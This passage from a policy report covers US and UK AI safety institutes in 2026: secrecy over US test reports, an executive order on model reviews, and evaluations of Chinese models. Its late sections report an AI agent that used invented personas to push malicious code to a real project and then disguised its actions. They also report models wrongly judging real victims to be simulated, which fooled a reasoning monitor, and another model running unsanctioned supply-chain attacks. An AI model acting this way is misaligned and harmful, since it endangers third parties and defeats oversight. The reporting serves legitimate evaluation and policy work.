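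The government had also been fighting Anthropic in court and had told its own agencies to stop using the company's products. Officials may have acted purely on the evidence, but without published reasons, outsiders would have struggled to tell a sincere safety measure from a political reprisal or a mistake. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

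Britain could not have used export controls this way, because they restrict what leaves a country and Fable 5 was an American product. British customers lost access to the model because of an American decision. If the US government had not acted, the UK institute could only have advised, warned or published.

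## The US order to stop publishing test reports in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the US institute to pause public reports on its model reviews. The institute was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. It had always been part of the executive branch, under the Commerce Department, but over a few months, and mostly out of public view, control over what it could publish moved from a standards agency to the White House.

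### The announcement that disappeared

The first visible sign came in May, when NIST removed the announcement of its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from its website. The Washington Post attributed the removal to sentiment within the White House, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also reposts news.

The announcement had become awkward after Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government could test new models much as the Food and Drug Administration tests drugs, so that companies would release them only after they were "proven safe". Much of the industry took this as a reversal of the administration's policy. Within hours Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, posted what amounted to a reply, saying that picking "winners and losers" was not the president's business.

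NIST's announcement named no model and gave no test scores, so it was of very little use to attackers. If the Post is right, someone in the White House disliked that the announcement made the government appear to be vetting AI models before release. There is no sign that taking the page down ended the agreements.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump also changed course on a formal review process, signing an order on 2 June less than two weeks after backing out of an earlier version (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). According to Washington lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the rejected May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. The other notable change was to add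 the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult.

The Federal Register has the full text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), much of which concerns defence against cyber-attacks. It gave agencies 30 days to start making security tools available to state and local authorities and to operators of critical infrastructure, "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". Where appropriate, this could include access to the most capable models. In April, small organisations like these had no public way to apply for Mythos. It also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse in which officials and industry volunteers look for software flaws, confirm them and coordinate repairs. If these measures work, they could make a hospital safer even if its staff never see test results.

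Section 3 of the order gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and determining the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, other defence officials.

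The order does not publicly define a covered model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that classification may let the government widen or narrow its review without public notice or consultation. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not count as a covered model on that ground alone.

Under the voluntary framework that the same agencies were to design, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

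Under the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the partners rather than to the public, so the government sees the model first, then the partners, then everyone else. The order sets no minimum length for the government's review and no period for the partners' early access. It also does not cover a developer that releases a model directly to the public without giving partners early access.

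The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" duties of confidentiality and security, and leaves the details to the framework. A developer handing over an unreleased model has good reason to want these duties, since one dishonest official could leak something worth billions of dollars. But the order does not require officials to publish a review's findings, or even to disclose that the review took place. The nearest provision allows them to share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate".

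The section ends with a provision that it cannot be read to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. A developer can therefore refuse a review, or release a model that did badly in one, without breaching the order. But the order leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market.

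The text does not mention the US institute. The three lead agencies must consult the director of NIST, the institute's parent agency, among other officials on the benchmark and framework, but the NSA director does not have to consult the NIST director on the covered-model determination. The institute, which had completed more than 40 evaluations, therefore had no guaranteed part in deciding which models needed one.

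According to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for Congress, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the new system could miss dangers if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

### The pause and the rivalry behind it

The Journal reported the pause a week after the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, the officials who told the institute to stop publishing included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The pause was to last while the administration implemented the order. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing. When the Journal asked about this, Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

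The Journal described the order as a win for both Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. However, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported on 18 June that a clash between the two men had deepened after the dispute over Anthropic's models. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Cairncross's head of policy was about to leave.

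Outside analysts also had doubts about the division of work. Congress created Cairncross's office in 2021 to oversee the government's response to new cyber threats, but Lawfare found it unclear whether the office was leading the response to Mythos. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the Treasury would lead the clearinghouse, while agencies with much of the government's cyber expertise would only be consulted.

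This makes the motive for the pause harder to determine. Officials may have feared that a report would help attackers, or wanted one agency to stop speaking publicly while others were still fighting over its work, or both. As far as outsiders can tell, the instruction covered the institute's reports generally rather than a particular finding that someone judged dangerous.

The public immediately lost little information about American models, because the institute had apparently published no test report on one since 2024. It might still have published one after an alarming result, but the June instruction turned its habit of not publishing into something closer to a rule. Reports on Chinese models still appeared afterwards.

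The stated reason for the pause also no longer applied once the White House finished the framework, which it did by the 1 August deadline. Yet in November the Associated Press still described the institute as having stopped publishing its research, and no official appears to have announced when reports on American models might resume.

### A framework for those invited

Some companies saw the new rules in draft. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration comments before the August deadline, and an official said the administration was talking to "many more" firms. Forlini reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the White House meeting on 4 August. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, companies without an invitation did not know what the framework contained.

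Some of it leaked within days, including the loosely defined conditions that a covered model be state of the art and pose a national security risk. The classified threshold may be more precise, but a company that has not seen it cannot use it to plan.

The framework leaves out open models, and according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* it also states that nothing in it restricts them after their release. This reassures people who build on such models, but it is an odd gap in a security review. Testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can repair or withdraw a closed model after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

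It was also unclear who the "trusted partners" would be and whether they could include foreign governments. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and the British government did not reply.

The government was meanwhile reviewing models. It worked closely with OpenAI before the company launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, Forlini reported, and Google said later that month that it had given officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part in the new programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In May, by contrast, NIST had named the companies with which it signed agreements.

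CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and it appears not to have been released by early December. By then, a lawsuit against federal agencies had begun. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported criticism from the nonprofit Protect Democracy and allegations that the administration could use the framework to hide manipulation and corruption. Because the rules are secret, such allegations are easy to make and hard for an honest official to rebut.

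### New promises and a reporting duty

The administration has since added to its arrangements with the companies without publishing the framework. On 29 September, six of the companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Ten days later the White House sounded much firmer. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website during testing. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model had not compromised the department's systems. Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quoted a statement from the leaders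 of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, which said that companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this process "is not optional".

The statement cited no law and specified no penalty for companies that fail to report. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but a voluntary agreement is a weak basis for a mandatory duty. The administration may be relying on pressure instead, which companies have reason to take seriously after Fable 5.

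The task force also told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". The same administration had not asked its own testers for such transparency. People can learn from a test report what a model might do before it happens, rather than finding out afterward from an incident report.

### The case for secrecy

Officials have only partly explained the pause in public. The Journal reported that the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos to carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons. The president wrote in the order that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations that require coordinated action" across government. The task force's October statement described a responsibility to protect government systems and "safeguard sensitive information".

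The order's sequence of releases is also a practical reason to withhold reports. If banks and hospitals are to repair their systems before criminals get a comparable tool, a government report that publicizes the model's best attacks in the meantime would defeat the purpose. A hostile intelligence service could learn from even a bare score which company's weights are worth stealing. One agency may not know which details another considers secret, so clearing reports through a single office could prevent accidental disclosures.

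This is a strong argument for temporarily withholding working attacks, unrepaired flaws and the exact test questions. It is a weaker argument for withholding a summary after the model is released, when anyone can probe it. The UK institute published Mythos's scores in April without the attack methods, and the American officials have not explained what harm that did. The argument hardly applies to the criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would reveal nothing about any model.

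Secrecy carries its own security risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. Keeping the material from the public does not remove that risk, and outsiders have little way to judge how well the government protects it.

### Objections from Congress and researchers

The best-documented objection from Congress came from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, who wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) accepted much of the security case, including the risk that adversaries would steal American technology, and wanted the NSA involved. But he asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible".

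Senator Ted Budd's reasons for asking the institute to resume publishing are mainly about competition with China (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and that the institute's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He did not argue that Americans needed to know about dangers in American models, so the administration could meet much of his request by publishing only reports on Chinese models.

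Budd also read the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The text is ambiguous, because the director's power to make "such a determination" follows a sentence that mentions both the threshold and the sharing. The phrase most naturally refers to the threshold, so the order may not have assigned the decision about sharing to anyone.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order because the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a given model meets it. If the benchmark is badly designed and misses a dangerous model, no qualified outsider is there to catch the error. The federation also objects that the order gives no criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can assess whether a company deserves early access.

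It proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards. These centres have secure facilities and experience with classified work. Their contracts limit outside business, so they would not depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

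Publishing the criteria would be an easy improvement, since a water company could then see whether it qualified. The outside check would help less than it appears to, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, already employs these centres under contract. They would be more independent of the developers than of the agency whose work they were checking. They might well find mistakes in the benchmark, but the public would still not learn how a particular model scored.

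OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, also called for a stronger institute in the week of the order, Gizmodo noted. It later asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. This does not necessarily mean that OpenAI supports resuming the reports, since a developer can benefit from a competent government tester without wanting every result published.

### Reporting to the White House

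In October the White House moved closer to running the institute directly. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters, citing The Information. A White House official cited problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leaders needed to be nearer to where the administration made decisions about AI. That month the president named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his AI czar.

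In the spring, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the institute. If so, the Commerce Department had already given away some of its control over the institute when Cairncross helped stop the reports in June.

On 8 November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement in a story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said the institute's connection to the White House was informal and that institute officials had recently been asked to report to a White House office. An informal arrangement leaves fewer records than a legal transfer, which could make it harder for Congress to find out who had stopped or changed a report.

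Critics told the news agency they feared that politics would affect decisions on issues from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that someone might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could make such policy. These fears concern what the arrangement permits, and the former officials' reported account of who answers to whom is not evidence that anyone has altered a result.

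Others saw an advantage in being close to the president, who might give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Its director, Chris Fall, had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. An institute this small and without a permanent leader may struggle to get other agencies to listen. The president's backing could help, but it would also let the president decide which findings were released.

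The institute had little legal protection against any of this. It began under an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump rescinded on his first day back in office. The commerce secretary had since renamed the institute and reportedly offered to share its management, neither of which required a vote in Congress.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute. It said in a statement that the president had established the Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his council of science advisers to report on risks, and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people".

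## Public US assessments of Chinese models

The US institute continued to publish reports on Chinese models, while its findings on American models stayed within the government or were released by the companies. It published the first report on a Chinese model in September 2025 and at least five more over the following year. It didn't need access agreements for these reports because the developers had already released the models, and it could run the DeepSeek and Z.ai models on its own servers.

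The institute shows how good a Chinese model is by comparing it with American ones. Its reports on Chinese models are therefore also where it has published scores for American models since the joint reports of 2024.

| Published | Chinese models | American models compared by name |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 |
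| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
| 23 July 2026 (with the UK institute) | Kimi K3 | None in the text |

A report on GLM-5.3, another Z.ai model, followed on 17 September. As of early December, NIST's news list for the institute had nothing newer on a Chinese model, but the list omits Kimi K2 Thinking, so it may be incomplete.

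### What the institute found

The first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, included a political message from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who said it was clear that "American AI dominates". When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.

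Later reports were plainer in tone and less one-sided. In December CAISI, as the institute was then called, judged that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still trailed older American models on hacking and software tasks. In May it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven tests.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called the model's safeguards and security "mixed". GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but it resisted jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese models. It refused most hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused when testers gave it only the technical task of building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Anyone who downloads the weights can also remove the model's tendency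 to refuse, so these results show only how easy it is to misuse through prompting.

### Measuring a gap in months

CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. According to DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with models released about two months earlier.

The institute's method comes from school testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The institute finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores and converts the abilities to points. It then looks for the date by which American models had reached the Chinese model's level. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points, similar to GPT-5 from August 2025, while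 GPT-5.5 got 1,260. This gap means GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

The result depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine tests, but fell far behind on the other three, which covered hacking puzzles (32% against 71%), abstract reasoning (46% against 79%) and translating programs into other programming languages (44% against 78%). The institute gave five subject areas equal weight, and hacking and abstract reasoning had only one test each. If it applied those weights to just these nine tests, those three tests carried half the weight in the model's overall score. The institute also estimated the hacking result from a subset of the puzzles.

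CAISI said it had committed to its set of tests beforehand, which addresses the concern that it picked tests DeepSeek would fail. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published results to check that it was running the model properly. It kept two of the tests private, with good reason, because public questions may have appeared in a model's training data. But outsiders can't rerun those two tests, which are among the three that matter most. CAISI promised a fuller account of its method "in the near future". The GLM-5.2 report explains how the trend lines were drawn but not how the tests were weighted.

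That report also has no abstract reasoning test. It puts GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old. But some of the apparent improvement since DeepSeek V4 Pro could come from dropping a subject in which Chinese models had done badly.

Estimates of the lag in hacking alone are closer together. The US institute rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, and the AI Security Institute found the same on its own short cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index and estimates a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3.

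### The Kimi K3 report

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, when people could use the model but probably not yet download it. The institutes wrote that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" had limited them to a selection of cyber tests, so the assessment rests mainly on two measures.

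One test used "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that the UK institute had used on Mythos. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the attack takes 32 steps. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models".

Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps over ten attempts, about half of the attack, but it completed the whole attack once. The other nine attempts must have averaged about 15 steps. For an attacker who can keep trying, the one success may matter more than the average. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. They repeated the cautions that came with the Mythos results, and noted that the test network's designers had deliberately included a route to the end.

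The other measure was ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. In the version described in the GLM-5.2 report, the model receives a copy of V8 containing the flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each stage, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, through reading and changing memory at will, to running any code the attacker likes ("arbitrary code execution").

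Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available credit, and GLM-5.2 earned 24%. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. This is the clearest difference in the report, because an attacker who can run code may be able to take over the machine, which is much more serious than crashing a browser. Still, no successes in 41 tries is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7% on similar tasks. The test also starts from a known flaw, so it measures how well a model can exploit published weaknesses, not whether it can find new ones. Such exploits are most useful against people who haven't updated their browsers.

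The institutes called all of this preliminary. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability has a wider margin of error than those for other models because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

The assessment also tested the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off. A criminal using the public versions would run into those safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The comparison shows which model is more capable, but a less capable model that agrees to help could be more useful to a criminal than a better one that refuses.

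### What readers learn about American models

The text of the Kimi K3 report does not specify which American models, or how many, are behind the averages of 28.5 steps and 20 exploits. An average of 20 exploits could come from two models with similar results or from one with 10 and another with 30. The caption of a chart of exploitation stages refers to "the model(s) in question", which suggests that the chart also pools their results.

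UK AISI and CAISI do not name the models that completed the network attack, but they report that the best ones succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. UK AISI had also reported six in ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. The match may be a coincidence, because the institutes describe the models that had completed the attack as "publicly released", and Mythos Preview was not.

Six days earlier, the GLM-5.2 report had been much more open. An appendix table gives scores for Mythos Preview by name, three months after the press reported that the US institute was testing it. These scores are official US results for a model that the public couldn't use, though they may not come from the April tests.

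| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 21.4% ± 0.9 |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 65.6% ± 2.8 | 70.5% ± 2.7 | 48.4% ± 3.0 | 39.3% ± 2.9 |
| Translating programs | 80.1% ± 2.5 | 78.0% ± 2.6 | 60.7% ± 4.0 | 41.7% ± 4.5 |

Mythos was far ahead at building exploits. On the hacking puzzles, it scored slightly below GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was already selling to the public, though the difference could be due to chance. Both results are relevant to the debate over whether Anthropic was right to withhold Mythos, but the opening summary of the report's cyber chapter names Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but not Mythos.

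The reports give much less detail about how American safeguards fail. The 8% figure in the 2025 announcement covers a group of American models, one of which could have done considerably worse than the rest. For the GLM-5.2 report, the institute tested the American models' safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, whereas in 2025 its staff had devised their own attack on ChatGPT Agent. The reports show roughly how capable the leading American models are, but they don't disclose what worried the testers or whether an American model could help someone make a biological weapon.

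The reports also help defenders estimate how long they have before anyone can download abilities like those of today's best American models. Based on its own comparison in July, the AI Security Institute urged defenders with access to the best closed models to act before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such abilities had now spread without those safeguards. They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also cite the US institute's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

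### Publishing during the pause

The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports came out five and six weeks after the reported pause. The White House had not yet finished its framework, so the pause had not simply expired.

No public statement establishes whether the instruction covered Chinese models. It may never have, since President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the institute to publish evaluations of them, as NIST noted in 2025, and officials would have had to set that directive aside to include them. Officials may instead have stopped all publication in June and then made an exception. Senator Budd evidently thought the pause threatened the work on Chinese models, since he cited the DeepSeek reports in his letter asking for publication to resume. The GLM-5.2 report appeared three weeks after that letter.

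The dates of the GLM-5.2 report don't show whether the White House reviewed it before publication. CAISI (2026) completed the assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. The published version gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it that day. A White House review could explain the nine-day gap, but so could ordinary proofreading.

The institute published a report on GLM-5.3 in September, so the Associated Press's statement in November that it had stopped publishing was too broad. By early December, NIST was also inviting comments on the institute's draft guidance for measuring how much AI adds to what a person can do, and had published its practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The missing publications are reports devoted to American models.

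### Confidentiality or mandate

The difference may arise because the institute owes confidentiality to its American partners but not to Z.ai or Moonshot. A developer might also stop sharing unreleased models if the institute published embarrassing results.

But the GLM-5.2 report shows that confidentiality, if the agreements require it, is not absolute. The institute published named scores for versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with the outer safeguards disabled, and for the restricted Mythos Preview. It could have tested the ordinary versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 as a paying customer, but it presumably needed the companies' cooperation to test these. Perhaps they agreed because the scores made their products look good next to a Chinese rival's. Confidentiality could still explain why the institute publishes capability scores but little about broken safeguards.

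The institute's mandate explains more of the pattern. The president has instructed the institute to publish on Chinese frontier models, and Lutnick welcomed the first report as proof of American leadership. NIST's current description of the institute's work includes assessing both "U.S. and adversary" systems, which doesn't prevent reports on American models but includes no instruction to publish them. An official could publish on Kimi K3 within a week of its release, but releasing a critical report on an American model would risk antagonizing a partner and perhaps the White House, with no instruction to cite in defense.

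## The UK institute in 2026: adverse findings and uncertain access

While the US institute was reporting on Chinese models, the UK institute published two unwelcome findings about its partners' models. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had targeted real people during one of its tests. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Also in September, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them.

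### Real targets in a routine test

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. They found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source software project. They stopped the evaluation within an hour and checked all its other runs over the following days. The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August in its *Incident Report*.

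The evaluation compared an existing cyber range with a new one. In each run, an agent had to solve a hacking challenge. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
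| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of a sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get its malicious code accepted. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people, and used them to press a real maintainer for approval. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, so nine in 43 is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

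The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. But it wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on human vigilance.

The institute was partly to blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going out of bounds, although agents also misbehaved when they could have solved the task properly. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the institute had no system for monitoring the runs live. It admitted it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. It had already seen models break the rules in other ways. On 21 July, it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

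This was not pre-deployment testing, because Anthropic had been supplying Mythos 5 to selected organisations since 9 June and OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July. The institute stressed that neither model was commercially available in the configuration it had tested. That is less reassuring for Mythos 5, because Glasswing partners receive it without Fable 5's classifiers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Those partners may have had something close to the tested configuration.

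The institute published its account seven days after the alert, compared with 28 days after the release of the upgraded Sonnet in 2024. It also had less choice than usual about publishing, because it had to tell GitHub, which hosts the project, and GitHub users who had dealt with the agent, and any of them could have gone public. The report shows that the institute will name its partners' models when something goes wrong, but it is weaker evidence that it would do so over a company's objection.

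The institute also advised organisations to be careful with code from outsiders and to join the National Cyber Security Centre's free early-warning service. An open-source maintainer could act on this advice without knowing which model was involved.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI responded

Anthropic said the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely and promised its own investigation, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI's comments in the same article are about a separate case, in which its models had internet access by mistake during tests by the company Irregular and broke into a real website.

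Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own on 30 July, and in September it published a detailed assessment of four of them. It called its models' behaviour misaligned and reckless, but wrote that Claude had never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence of its actions. Anthropic explicitly excluded the UK institute's case, which it had not yet assessed. The institute had reported a month earlier that one agent in that case had disguised its earlier activity and another had offered to cooperate with others. People who read only Anthropic's September assessment would not have learned of either behaviour.

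The institute and Anthropic published separate investigations of the July incident on 23 October. AISI (2026) examined it as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model had not reliably acted as intended or respected the limits it had been given. The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less marked results in other companies' models.

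They also warned that such excuses could make models harder to monitor. Anthropic had already found this problem when testing its monitors on its own incidents. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed an attack by Mythos 5 because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about why newer models behave better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The possible explanations are improved training and greater awareness of being tested. In Anthropic's own simulated exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suggested in September that changes in training were responsible. If the newer models are instead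 better at recognising a test, the improvement may not carry over to real use. Outsiders know about the disagreement because the institute had its own transcripts and published its analysis.

The August report's effect on what the companies did is harder to show. Anthropic has added pre-release tests for this kind of behaviour, including a hacking exercise deliberately broken so that it has no legitimate solution. It has also improved its monitoring and set requirements that outside testers must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. But it described these measures in connection with its own incidents. OpenAI attributes its stricter controls on training and testing to an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The clearest direct result of the institute's report is Anthropic's October investigation. Neither company appears to have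 withdrawn a model because of the report.

The institute changed its own practice more visibly. It scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, began building monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and planned an independent review by METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. On 1 October the institute published an update on its security changes and remaining work.

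If Anthropic's new security requirements for outside testers also apply to governments, the institute must now meet them before it can examine the company's most dangerous models. OpenAI promised to send outside testers "recommended security controls" for high-risk work on Astra. After July, both companies have good reason to ask for such precautions. But an institute with no legal right of access could do little if a company cited them as a reason to refuse it a model.

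### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety framework, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and stronger at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

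By contrast, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, reported that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts software that other people will install. The testers had asked Astra only to complete a cyber evaluation, but it created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects, much as Mythos 5 had tried to do in reality.

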